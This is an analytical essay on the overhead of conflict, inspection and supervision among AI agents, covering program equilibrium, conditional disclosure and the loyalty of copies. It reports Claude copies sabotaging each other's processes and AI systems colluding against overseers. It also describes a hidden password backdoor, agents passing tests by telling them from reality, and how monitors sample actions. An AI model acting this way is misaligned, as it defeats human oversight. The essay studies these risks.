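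Mergers also save much less when some agents stay out. If three agents have 100 units each, with everything exposed and m at 1, each spends 67 units on arms and ends up with 33. If two of them merge, the merged agent and the outsider each spend 75 and end up with 75. The two that merged gain only a little, from 33 to 37.5 each, while the outsider goes from 33 to 75 without merging.

All three could have 100 each if they merged. But once two have merged, the outsider can refuse any offer below 75, and it gets 150 if it splits the gains from a full merger evenly with the pair. Every agent would therefore like to be the last to join, and they all keep arming while they wait. An agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins would solve this for three agents, but with a million it would give each one a veto.

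An agent can also stay separate and change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises a person called Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, paying would gain the AI nothing, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking its word counts as a heavy loss, she can believe it, and the AI does better even by its original goals. This only makes sense for an agent that depends on how others treat it and whose goals others can at least partly observe. An agent far stronger than everyone else would not need to do this.

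Such changes could cause large losses that would not appear in a military budget. Miller and colleagues expect that where many equally strong agents compete to survive, each would give up nearly all of its original goals and adopt goals that make others treat it well. These agents might own no weapons and still get very little of what they first wanted.

### Why agents might arm anyway

A merger on these terms requires the agents to agree on how the arms race would have ended. If one agent claims that it could build a large fleet within a year, its rival has reason to doubt the claim, because a weaker agent would say the same to get a higher weight. Building the fleet may be the only convincing proof, but the agents would then use up many of the resources they were trying to save by avoiding the race.

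The agents have less wasteful ways to settle the question if they can bind themselves. The doubting agent could promise a higher weight if the claim passes a test, and promise not to exploit whatever the test reveals. Clifton argues that agents able to make and accept disclosures on such terms always have an efficient outcome available, so the remaining possible obstacle is proving that a disclosure is true.

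A cruder method is for the agents to fight a trial war over a small part of their resources, after binding themselves to divide the rest according to the result. If each agent could put at most 1 unit of its 100 into the trial, the contest would use up 1 percent of their resources instead of 50. The agents would have to enforce that limit strictly, because the trial decides the whole prize and is therefore worth as much effort as a real war. A small battle may also fail to predict who would win a long war, in which the capacity to replace losses matters more.

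Another objection is that Fearon's puzzle treats each state as a single decision-maker, and the parties may not be. He sets aside leaders who benefit from war while others suffer the harm, although he considers this case very important in practice. In his $100 example, suppose a ruler keeps a tenth of what the country gets in peace but half of what it wins in war, and bears none of the costs. War is then worth $25 to the ruler, while even a settlement that gave the country the entire $100 would be worth only $10. A civilization of many agents could contain parts with similar incentives, such as a defence network that receives more resources when it reports more threats.

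The other side could pay the ruler directly, and a merger could give each faction its own weight. Separate weights would reward agents for splitting into factions unless each side's total weight stayed fixed. But internal politics does not always make agreement harder. In a book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make adversaries more willing to limit their arms.

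### Demands fixed in advance

Two unitary agents that know each other's strength exactly still have to agree on a settlement. If each has 100 units, they would have 200 to divide if they merged, but would get only 50 each from an arms race. Both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than 50. The more waste they can avoid, the wider this range of divisions becomes, and the more an agent can gain by committing to a demand before negotiating.

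Suppose each agent can bind itself, before they meet, to accept no less than 140. If neither does, they split the 200 evenly. If only one does, the other accepts the remaining 60, because the race would give it only 50. If both do, they race, because they cannot both get 140.

| What an agent gets | If the other is flexible | If the other demands 140 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays flexible | 100 | 60 |
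| It demands 140 | 140 | 50 |

An agent does better by binding itself unless it thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that the other has done so. If neither can see what the other has done, one equilibrium is for each to bind itself with 80 percent probability. They then race in 64 percent of encounters and get 68 units each on average, losing nearly a third of what they could have had. Different demands would change these figures, but in this example agents that can commit perfectly still waste a far larger share of their resources than human societies spend on arms.

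If an agent can show its rival that it is already bound, the rival's best reply is to give in. This creates a commitment race, in which each agent has a reason to bind itself as early as possible, perhaps before it knows who else exists or what they want. Clifton concludes that neither stronger commitment nor better disclosure solves this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to.

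Threats raise the same difficulty. The AI that Miller and colleagues describe could rewrite itself to punish Alice if she treats it badly, even if doing so also harms the AI, just as it could to reward her. Its targets could respond by rewriting themselves to treat giving in to blackmail as a huge loss. If both sides have rewritten themselves before they meet, neither gives in and the threat is carried out. Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible than they are now could therefore encourage more agents to try threats and increase the losses from conflict.

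Obvious solutions, which game theorists call focal points, make a clash less likely. An even split is one example, if both sides agree on what counts as equal. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AI systems may lack them. Human armies can agree to spare cities and civilians because both sides have them, while an AI may have neither. Civilizations that developed separately might have the same problem.

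Agents can also choose commitments that do less damage when they clash. Clifton lists several proposals, including one by Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of fairness. An agent that considers 100 each fair accepts a demand for 140 often enough to limit the waste, but not so often that the aggressor gains by making it. If it accepts 55 percent of the time, for example, the aggressor would expect 99.5 units, slightly less than the 100 it could get by asking for a fair split. The resisting agent would expect 55.5 units, compared with 60 if it always gave in, so it gives up little to deter the demand.

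Clifton also suggests layers of conditional commitments. Each agent binds itself to a demand, to a second bargaining procedure in case the demands clash, to a third in case the second fails, and so on. Two agents that both insisted on 140 might then settle at a later layer without racing. But a rival that knows about the later layers has less reason to give in at the first, so an agent that expects others to give in may prefer to have no later layers. The layers also work only if both agents have adopted compatible procedures.

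*Safe Pareto improvements*, proposed by Oesterheld and Conitzer, are meant to deal with this reluctance. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties end up bargaining, so nobody has to predict who would have given in. In the example, the two agents would send representatives to bargain exactly as they would have anyway, with the same chance of a clash, but would bind themselves in advance to replace any resulting arms race with an even split. All other outcomes would stay the same. Each agent would then get 100 units instead of 50 in the 64 percent of encounters that end in a clash, and the average would rise from 68 to 100.

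The representatives have to keep bargaining as though a clash meant a real arms race. If they treated it as an even split, nobody would accept 60, so an agent that had expected 140 would be worse off and would refuse the scheme. Surrogate goals apply a related idea to threats. An AI's designers make it respond to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, just as it responds to threats against what they value. A threatener can then threaten the harmless act with the same effect, and little is lost if it carries out the threat.

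Safe Pareto improvements require agents with strong powers of commitment and disclosure. They also leave the agents something to bargain over. Replacing the race with a split of 120 to 80 would benefit both too, and each would prefer to get the 120, but they would at least be bargaining over how to divide a gain. An agent that wants to avoid the race has good reason to accept either version, although it could still commit to accepting only the one it prefers.

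### When the power to commit arrives

All these solutions assume that the agents can already make binding commitments. Clifton points out that the ability to start a destructive conflict may come first. Early AI systems might be able to launch attacks before they can design successors, examine each other's workings or foresee conflicts. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor might put it off, because the work takes time that a rival could use to get ahead.

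The danger is greatest while relative strength is changing. In a longer version of Fearon's example, $100 is at stake in each of ten years, and a single war costing each side $20 would decide who gets all of it. A and B are equally strong now, but from next year A would have a 90 percent chance of winning. Fighting now is worth $480 to B. If B waits, it can get at most $100 this year and $110 over the other nine, because A could expect to get the rest by fighting. A would gladly promise B half of the money every year, which is worth $500 to B, and if A could bind itself to that promise now, there would be no war. But once A is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise, so B attacks while the two are still equal.

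Goldstein expects power shifts like this between humans and AI systems because AI abilities may grow quickly and in jumps. He proposes capping that growth to make bargains easier to keep. The same reasoning applies to two AI systems that improve at different rates. A side that attacks early enough may also remove its rival for good, and its low defence share would then result from conquest rather than agreement.

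An early period of heavy arming adds little by itself to a civilization's total overhead. If output were constant, spending half of it on arms for a thousand years would use 0.00005 percent of everything a civilization produces in a billion years. Commitments made in that period could add far more, because they may be permanent. If an agent fixes a demand forever while it controls a few data centres, that demand would still bind its successors when they control a galaxy. Clifton therefore thinks it would help if early AI systems could reason about bargaining just well enough to avoid catastrophic commitments, even if they could not yet solve its hard problems.

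## Inspecting another agent's code

A promise not to arm is worth little to a rival that cannot check it. Software agents might be able to check it by reading each other's programs. A branch of game theory studies agents that can read each other's programs in this way. Its theorems are solid, but most concern programs a few lines long.

### Program equilibrium

Suppose two agents have 100 units each, all exposed to seizure. Each must choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stay unarmed or spend 50 units on arms. If both stay unarmed, each keeps 100. If both arm, they produce 100 between them and take 50 each. If only one arms, it produces 50, seizes the other's 100 and ends up with 150.

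| What an agent gets | If the other stays unarmed | If the other arms |
|---|---|---|
| It stays unarmed | 100 | 0 |
| It arms | 150 | 50 |

Each agent gets 50 units more by arming, whatever the other does. So both arm and get 50 each, although they would get 100 each if both stayed unarmed. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call staying unarmed "cooperating" and arming "defecting".

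Now suppose that each agent submits a program to make the choice, and each program receives the other's source code before it runs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither agent could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always arm are still an equilibrium. But a program can now base its choice on the other's code, so an agent that replaces a peaceful program with an aggressive one may cause the other program to arm too. The agent would then get 50 units instead of the 150 it hoped for, which is less than the 100 it would have kept by staying peaceful.

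### Matching, proving and simulating

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the other agent's program has exactly the same text, and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, both stay unarmed, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to a 1984 paper.

This works only if the two programs match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer's comment, which has no effect on what a program does but is enough to make two versions defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Two civilizations in contact could agree to use the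 same code, but they would then have to adopt every later fix at the same moment.

Barasz and colleagues prefer a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When one FairBot meets another, both cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

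Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can prove facts about arithmetic and therefore, by encoding texts as numbers, facts about programs and proofs. Take any statement S. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that the other will.
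2. A proof of S would prove that both cooperate. So if S has a proof, both searches succeed, both programs cooperate, and S is true.
3. The system can establish this from the code of the two programs, so it can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate", and suppose that L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. From L and the fact that L has a proof, it can prove that both programs cooperate, and by step 2 they do. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is L itself, so the system has proved L. L therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

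The circle leads to cooperation only because FairBot acts on proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. By the same reasoning, two of these programs defect against each other, so two agents that trusted each other in this way would both end up armed. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that when FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. The outcome of this pairing had been an open problem.

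Two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. But a real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for, and the argument works only if that limit is high enough. With a limit of ten characters, a program could not even prove that an opponent that always defects will defect. Critch and colleagues think a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty for that. Trying every text in alphabetical order would take far too long, so practical agents would need a more efficient search. One agent could also send the other the proof, since checking a proof takes much less work than finding it.

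FairBot also cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will, so it defects against an opponent that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to prove anything about. Even tidy code can be hard to verify. Suppose an agent stays unarmed unless it finds evidence of a threat, and there is none to find. To prove that this agent will stay unarmed, FairBot has to prove that the agent's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than any proof the search would consider. In one such pairing, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

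In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of proving things about it. If two programs always simulated each other, they would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If ε is 5 percent, a chain of such programs simulating each other is 20 programs long on average. The last one cooperates outright and each earlier one copies that choice, so both agents stay unarmed.

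A program that always arms would get 150 units when Oesterheld's program cooperated outright and 50 otherwise. With ε at 5 percent it would average 55, so its owner would do better to cooperate. In this example, aggression is the better choice only if ε is more than one-half. The victim would still lose everything in 5 percent of its encounters with an aggressor, which matters a great deal if a loss is final. Lowering ε to 1 percent reduces that risk but lengthens the average chain to 100 programs.

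An agent can simulate a program without understanding it, so this method could work on a neural network. Oesterheld proved that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Agents therefore do not need to use the same method to check each other, unless one of them cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

Simulations multiply when there are more than two parties. If each program simulates two others 95 percent of the time, it starts 1.9 simulations on average, each of which starts another 1.9, and the tenth generation has about 600. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) avoid this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party more than the others could hold it down to, and some of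 these outcomes are impossible without the shared sequence. The scheme also requires that programs can't tell when they are being simulated, since they could otherwise cooperate in simulation and defect in reality.

### Experiments with small programs

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) examines nine proof-based programs, which make 45 pairings if each program also meets itself. The researchers used Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, to prove how each pairing turns out. They then built a system of AI agents that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into checked proofs, and it proved 40 of the 45 results again without help. They also used the results to list the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma in which each party picks one of the nine programs. Many of these equilibria involved cooperation, which is never part of an equilibrium in the ordinary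 game. The theory therefore works for programs this simple, and machines can do most of the reasoning.

Real inspectors would usually see less than the full source code. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of eight programs only a set of probabilities about which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

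Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs had to be 80 percent sure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50 percent sure, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 with another way of generating the information. When they had to be certain, cooperation required full transparency. These figures depend on the choice of programs, but an agent deciding whether to disarm would probably want to be nearly certain, because it might not survive a mistake. Duclaux and colleagues see this kind of cooperation as a danger, because AI systems might use it to collude against their human overseers.

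*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs. The researchers showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

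An agreement not to arm could still work if inspections were wrong 12 percent of the time. In the example with 100 units each, suppose each agent misjudges the other at that rate and arms whenever it expects the other to. Two honest agents would average 94 units each, while an agent that always armed would average 62. However, an honest agent that mistook an aggressor for a peaceful neighbour would lose everything.

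In a second experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other with access to each other's code. Each copy then saw its opponent's program and the results and wrote a new program, for ten programs in all. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and all three types scored best against the non-deceptive one. The researchers also modelled what would happen if successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

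This is weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation, because players who meet for ten rounds can also maintain cooperation by retaliating. The programs read code most at the start of the experiment, and later ones relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

### Whether the code shown is the code in control

All of this assumes that the program an agent reveals is the one that will make its decisions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists proving this among the practical obstacles. A civilization could show a peaceful program and run another. It could also run the peaceful program on every computer its rival knows about, while a different one commands a hidden fleet. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware, search for undeclared machines, and return often enough to notice changes.

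Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each party can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if there were no inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides then defect. This holds however much else the inspectors see, so even extensive, accurate records of peaceful factories are useless if the agent can hide a fleet large enough to win.

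A merger only partly avoids the problem. The agents can build their joint successor together and check each part of it, but each still has to make sure that the other has handed over everything it owns.

### Agents that nobody can read

Today's most capable AI systems, called frontier models, are neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible. Because a network's commitments may be implicit in its learned numbers, Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

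One way around this is to have a small, readable program control the most dangerous decisions. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, for example, the language model submits a program that anyone can read, even though nobody can fully interpret the model itself. A learned system in command of a fleet could likewise be required to send every order to fire through a short program that blocks attacks. Inspectors would then only need to verify that program and make sure that no order can bypass it. But the learned system might still do harm in other ways, such as ramming its target with a cargo ship or persuading someone else to attack.

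Another option is to put a copy of the agent in many invented situations and watch what it does. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can behave differently in any situation outside the tests, so testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real situation. The situations that matter most may be the hardest to stage. An agent that has promised never to attack a defenceless neighbour might pass every test because it never believes the neighbour is defenceless.

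An agent's makers could give it a secret password of 300 random bits that switches it from peace to attack. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible passwords, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no feasible amount of guessing is likely to find it. Someone reading ordinary source code might notice that the program checks for a password, but the same mechanism could be much harder to spot in a neural network.

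Inspecting a whole civilization may also be expensive, even if it hides nothing. Clifton suggests that its willingness to fight may depend on factors that are difficult to compress, so that inspectors could learn it only by simulating what the civilization would do. Suppose they simulated a thousand scenarios lasting a year each, and each simulation cost as much as the civilization produces in a year. The total would equal 40,000 years of military spending at the human share of 2.5 percent. Civilizations change, so inspectors would have to repeat the exercise. Doing so every 40,000 years would cost as much as keeping armed forces on the human scale, though doing it once in a billion years would be trivial by comparison. Simpler simulations would cost less but might leave out factors that determine whether the civilization fights. Rivals would therefore do better with agreements that depend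 on a few facts they can check than with ones that require predicting a whole society.

### Proving strength without revealing weakness

Inspection can also reveal too much, and Coe and Vaynman think this is why arms control is so rare. Someone who counts the missiles at a base also learns where the base is and how it is guarded. If a rival needs to see more than a state can safely show, the two cannot reach an agreement, even if it would save them both money. But Vaynman finds that in periods of domestic political change, states that had expected deception sometimes accept agreements with intensive verification.

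The problem could be worse for software. A rival with an agent's complete code could search it for inputs that crash or mislead the agent, and test them on a private copy. The code might also reveal the worst deal the agent would accept. Knowing an opponent's plans could raise decisiveness (m) and give both sides a reason to spend more on arms.

Di Giovanni and Clifton describe two countries that both claim a territory. Country 1 makes an offer, and if Country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is Country 2's weak point. For illustration, say the territory is worth 100, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, and Country 2 would win 80 percent of the time with a strong army and 20 percent with a weak one. Country 2 would then reject any offer below 60 if its army were strong, but would accept an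 offer of almost nothing if its army were weak.

If Country 1 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Country 2's army is strong, a tiny offer earns it nearly 70 on average, while a safe offer of 60 would leave it only 40. Country 1 therefore makes the tiny offer, and war follows whenever the army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover its weak point, which Country 1 could then attack.

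Di Giovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which each side reveals its secrets only to a rival that has made a matching commitment. They suggest that AI agents could do this by each putting a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report back only what the agreement calls for, such as how to divide the territory. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Human inspectors can't offer this protection because they remember what they have seen. If the box works, it largely removes the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

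Both sides would have to be sure that the box was secure. They would again face the problem of knowing what a machine really does, though for one purpose-built machine instead of a whole civilization. Di Giovanni and Clifton mention a possible alternative, secure multi-party computation, which is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

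Even a permitted report could leak a secret. Country 2's weak point is in one of two places, so a single bit would reveal which. A copy free to choose between awarding 61 units and 61.1 could send that bit to its owner. The agents would have to fix the rule for dividing the territory precisely enough to leave the copies no such choice.

False information is a harder problem, because an agent could send in a copy with false memories, for example of ships it does not own. The box would keep those memories secret but could not verify them. Physical inspectors might still have to count the ships, which would again risk exposing targets. Di Giovanni and Clifton regard their scheme as an ideal, since neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough, or can commit firmly enough, to use it.

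### What inspection costs

Inspection is part of a society's overhead, and inspectors do guard labor as soldiers do. It saves resources only if it uses fewer than the arms it replaces. Two rivals that would each devote 2.5 percent of their output to arms gain nothing from an inspection system that takes 3 percent of each one's output. If all their output were exposed and they would otherwise devote half of it to arms, inspection could take far more than 3 percent and still save resources.

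One part of this work, writing the proofs, is quickly becoming easier. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. AI agents can also write very long proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, most of it machine-written, is about 13 million lines of Lean.

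The newer proofs are narrower than the seL4 proof, which established that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. One, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it does not show that the library gives correct answers. Proofs about ordinary software do not extend to learned systems such as Claude.

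A proof also needs an exact definition of what the program must not do. Programmers can define a memory error precisely, but an attack is much harder to define. Lasers that protect a star from stray objects, for example, could also burn a neighbour's ships. A definition strict enough to rule out every attack might also stop a civilization from protecting itself.

The total work also depends on who does it. If each of a million agents examined all the others from scratch, they would carry out about a trillion inspections. If each agent instead published its code with a proof that the others could check, there would be far less work, but each would show its weaknesses to 999,999 possible enemies. To keep their code secret, the agents would need either a secure box for each pair, about 500 billion in all, or a single box that all million of them trusted.

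## Copying: supervisors, backups and soldiers

If a million copies of one agent all want the same thing, they might need hardly any of the many inspections that a million agents that distrust one another need. Human organizations need guards largely because their members want different things. Employers, for example, want more effort than workers want to give, and by Bowles and Jayadev's broad count, 15.7 percent of the American labour force worked as supervisors in 2002. If copying could give every member of an organization the same goals, it might save much of the work of supervising and guarding them.

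### Many workers with one goal

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers hypothetical programs, called emulations, that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the computer for the next one. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape this treatment. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to be more productive and to outbid other emulations for computing power.

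The same procedure could supply guards who need little supervision. The group would test an emulation's loyalty, save it, and staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work, before its views had time to change.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that shared goals would also let organizations grow much larger. Bigger companies spread their fixed costs over more output, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, which tends to limit a company's size. Much of the coordination cost comes from conflicting interests. Managers have to audit their subordinates, and people with different aims can't rely on each other to tell the truth. If every worker were an AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, they could trust each other's answers. Looking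 only at efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not run an entire economy. In the contest model, that would reduce both the number of rivals, N, and the guarding inside each one.

Rohin Shah objected in a comment that a company's plan can be too large and complicated for its members to understand, even if they all support it. Dai replied that the company could let its divisions operate like separate firms and intervene only where coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem, though Dai remained somewhat unsure.

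Experiments show that agents with a common goal can still hinder each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 configurations, with equal computing budgets. Teams did up to 81 percent better in financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, and up to 70 percent worse in planning tasks where each step depends on the last. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, the team amplified errors 17.2 times. A coordinator that checked the work reduced this to 4.4 times. The models are now old, but the result suggests that some of what human supervisors do would be useful even among perfectly loyal workers.

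### Whether copies want the same thing

Copies of a present-day AI model share the same learned numbers, but they get many of their aims from instructions. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With two earlier models, most runs ended by force or had not ended after four hours.

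Milder conflicts also waste resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave between 4 and 16 researchers an AI agent each and a shared computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Copies of Claude Opus 5 that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single copy serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others improved the result at every team size. This agent made up a fifth of the smallest teams and about 6 percent of the largest, similar to the share of supervisors in human workforces.

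A civilization would therefore have to give its copies the same goals as well as the same code. A goal such as "protect this galaxy" means the same thing to every copy. Goals that refer to the agent itself are a particular problem, because "protect yourself" means protecting a different agent for each copy. If an agent's main aim is its own survival, two copies become rivals as soon as there is only enough power for one.

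### Keeping copies loyal

Copies that all start with the same goals may not keep them. However, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) concludes that an institution run by AI systems could probably keep its goals for millions of years, if its builders can first create AI systems with the goals they intend, which no one can yet do reliably.

One safeguard is digital error correction. Suppose a computer stores every bit of a file five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day. A bit is permanently corrupted only if at least three of its copies flip on the same day. If each copy has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and the file is a petabyte (a million gigabytes), the chance of any lasting error in a billion years is about 0.003 percent. With three copies of each bit, the expected number of errors would be nearly a million. Storing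 all of a civilization's data five times would take a lot of extra storage, but it would take little to do so for only the files that define its goals.

This protects stored data from accidents, but an agent also changes as it learns. Its goals may be spread across many habits of thought, as they seem to be in humans, so new experience could alter them even if every computer worked perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting agents to a state that the institution has already tested. An agent that sorts cargo could start afresh every morning, but a researcher's work depends on what it learned yesterday. Instead of resetting the researcher, copies that have spent less time on the problem, and so have had less chance to change, could check each of its designs before anyone used it.

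The institution could test loyalty by placing copies in simulated crises or showing them suspicious behaviour they should report. Unlike an inspector of a foreign agent, the institution built the agent and can run it thousands of times from any saved state. Testers as capable as the agent can also notice any flaw in a simulation that would give the test away. Some situations are still impossible to fake. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the agent closely whenever it meets one, and using tools that read its internal computations. Making more copies adds little testing, because one set of tests covers every copy that starts from the same state.

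The economist Robin Hanson doubts that all this would be easy. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) observes that organisms and human organizations achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change along with their skills. Finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources. An institution that always returns to one saved copy avoids the problem but loses much of what the other copies learned, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Dai replies that newly designed AI systems, unlike emulations of different people, could probably specialise without changing their goals.

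The most cautious institutions could ban philosophy, or stop developing technology, to keep their agents from encountering ideas that might change them. The lost output would count as overhead even if enforcing the bans required few guards. A ban on new technology would not reduce output in a civilization whose technology is already mature, but it could reduce output greatly before then.

### The cost of supervision

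Suppose each supervisor watches k agents, and higher supervisors watch the lower ones in the same way. With a million workers and k at 10, there are 100,000 supervisors at the lowest level, 10,000 above them, and so on up to a single one at the top. That makes 111,111 supervisors among 1,111,111 agents, or 10 percent. In general, W workers need

W/k + W/k² + W/k³ + … = W/(k − 1)

supervisors, so supervisors make up 1/k of the total.

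| Agents per supervisor (k) | Supervisors' share of all agents | Levels of supervisors above a trillion workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 10% | 12 |
| 100 | 1% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 |

The American figure of 15.7 percent corresponds to a k of about 6. For supervision to fall to 2.5 percent, the share of output that humans spend on armed forces, k would have to be 40.

A tall hierarchy also has more points where supervision can fail. If 1 percent of the links between supervisors and those they watch are faulty, about 11 percent of workers under twelve levels of supervisors have a faulty link somewhere above them, compared with 4 percent under four levels.

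For software, k should measure computing power, not the number of agents. A monitor that uses a hundredth as much computing power as the agent it watches adds about 1 percent to the total, even if every agent has its own monitor. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the team by dividing up the work, and the other 999 helped. Separate software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed all the team's actions. The team's overhead consisted of those checks and any slowdown caused by its restrictions, so setting k to 999, the number of helpers per lead, would be a poor way to estimate it.

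Supervisors could save effort by checking a random sample of actions. If they check 1 percent, they have a 99.3 percent chance of catching a plot that needs 500 incriminating steps, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a single disastrous act. Finnveden and colleagues expect a serious attempt to bring down an institution to need many steps that look dangerous. If so, sampling would work well against it. Firing a weapon may take only one step, so the agents that control weapons would need constant supervision.

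Finnveden and colleagues also argue that the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person outside its control at all times, using only a small fraction of output. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. Watching 8.2 billion people at that price would cost about $720 trillion a year, more than six times world output in 2025. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest rate, the cost would drop to about 2 percent of 2025 output within ten years. At the slowest rate, it would drop to 3 percent in thirty years. Economic growth would reduce the share further.

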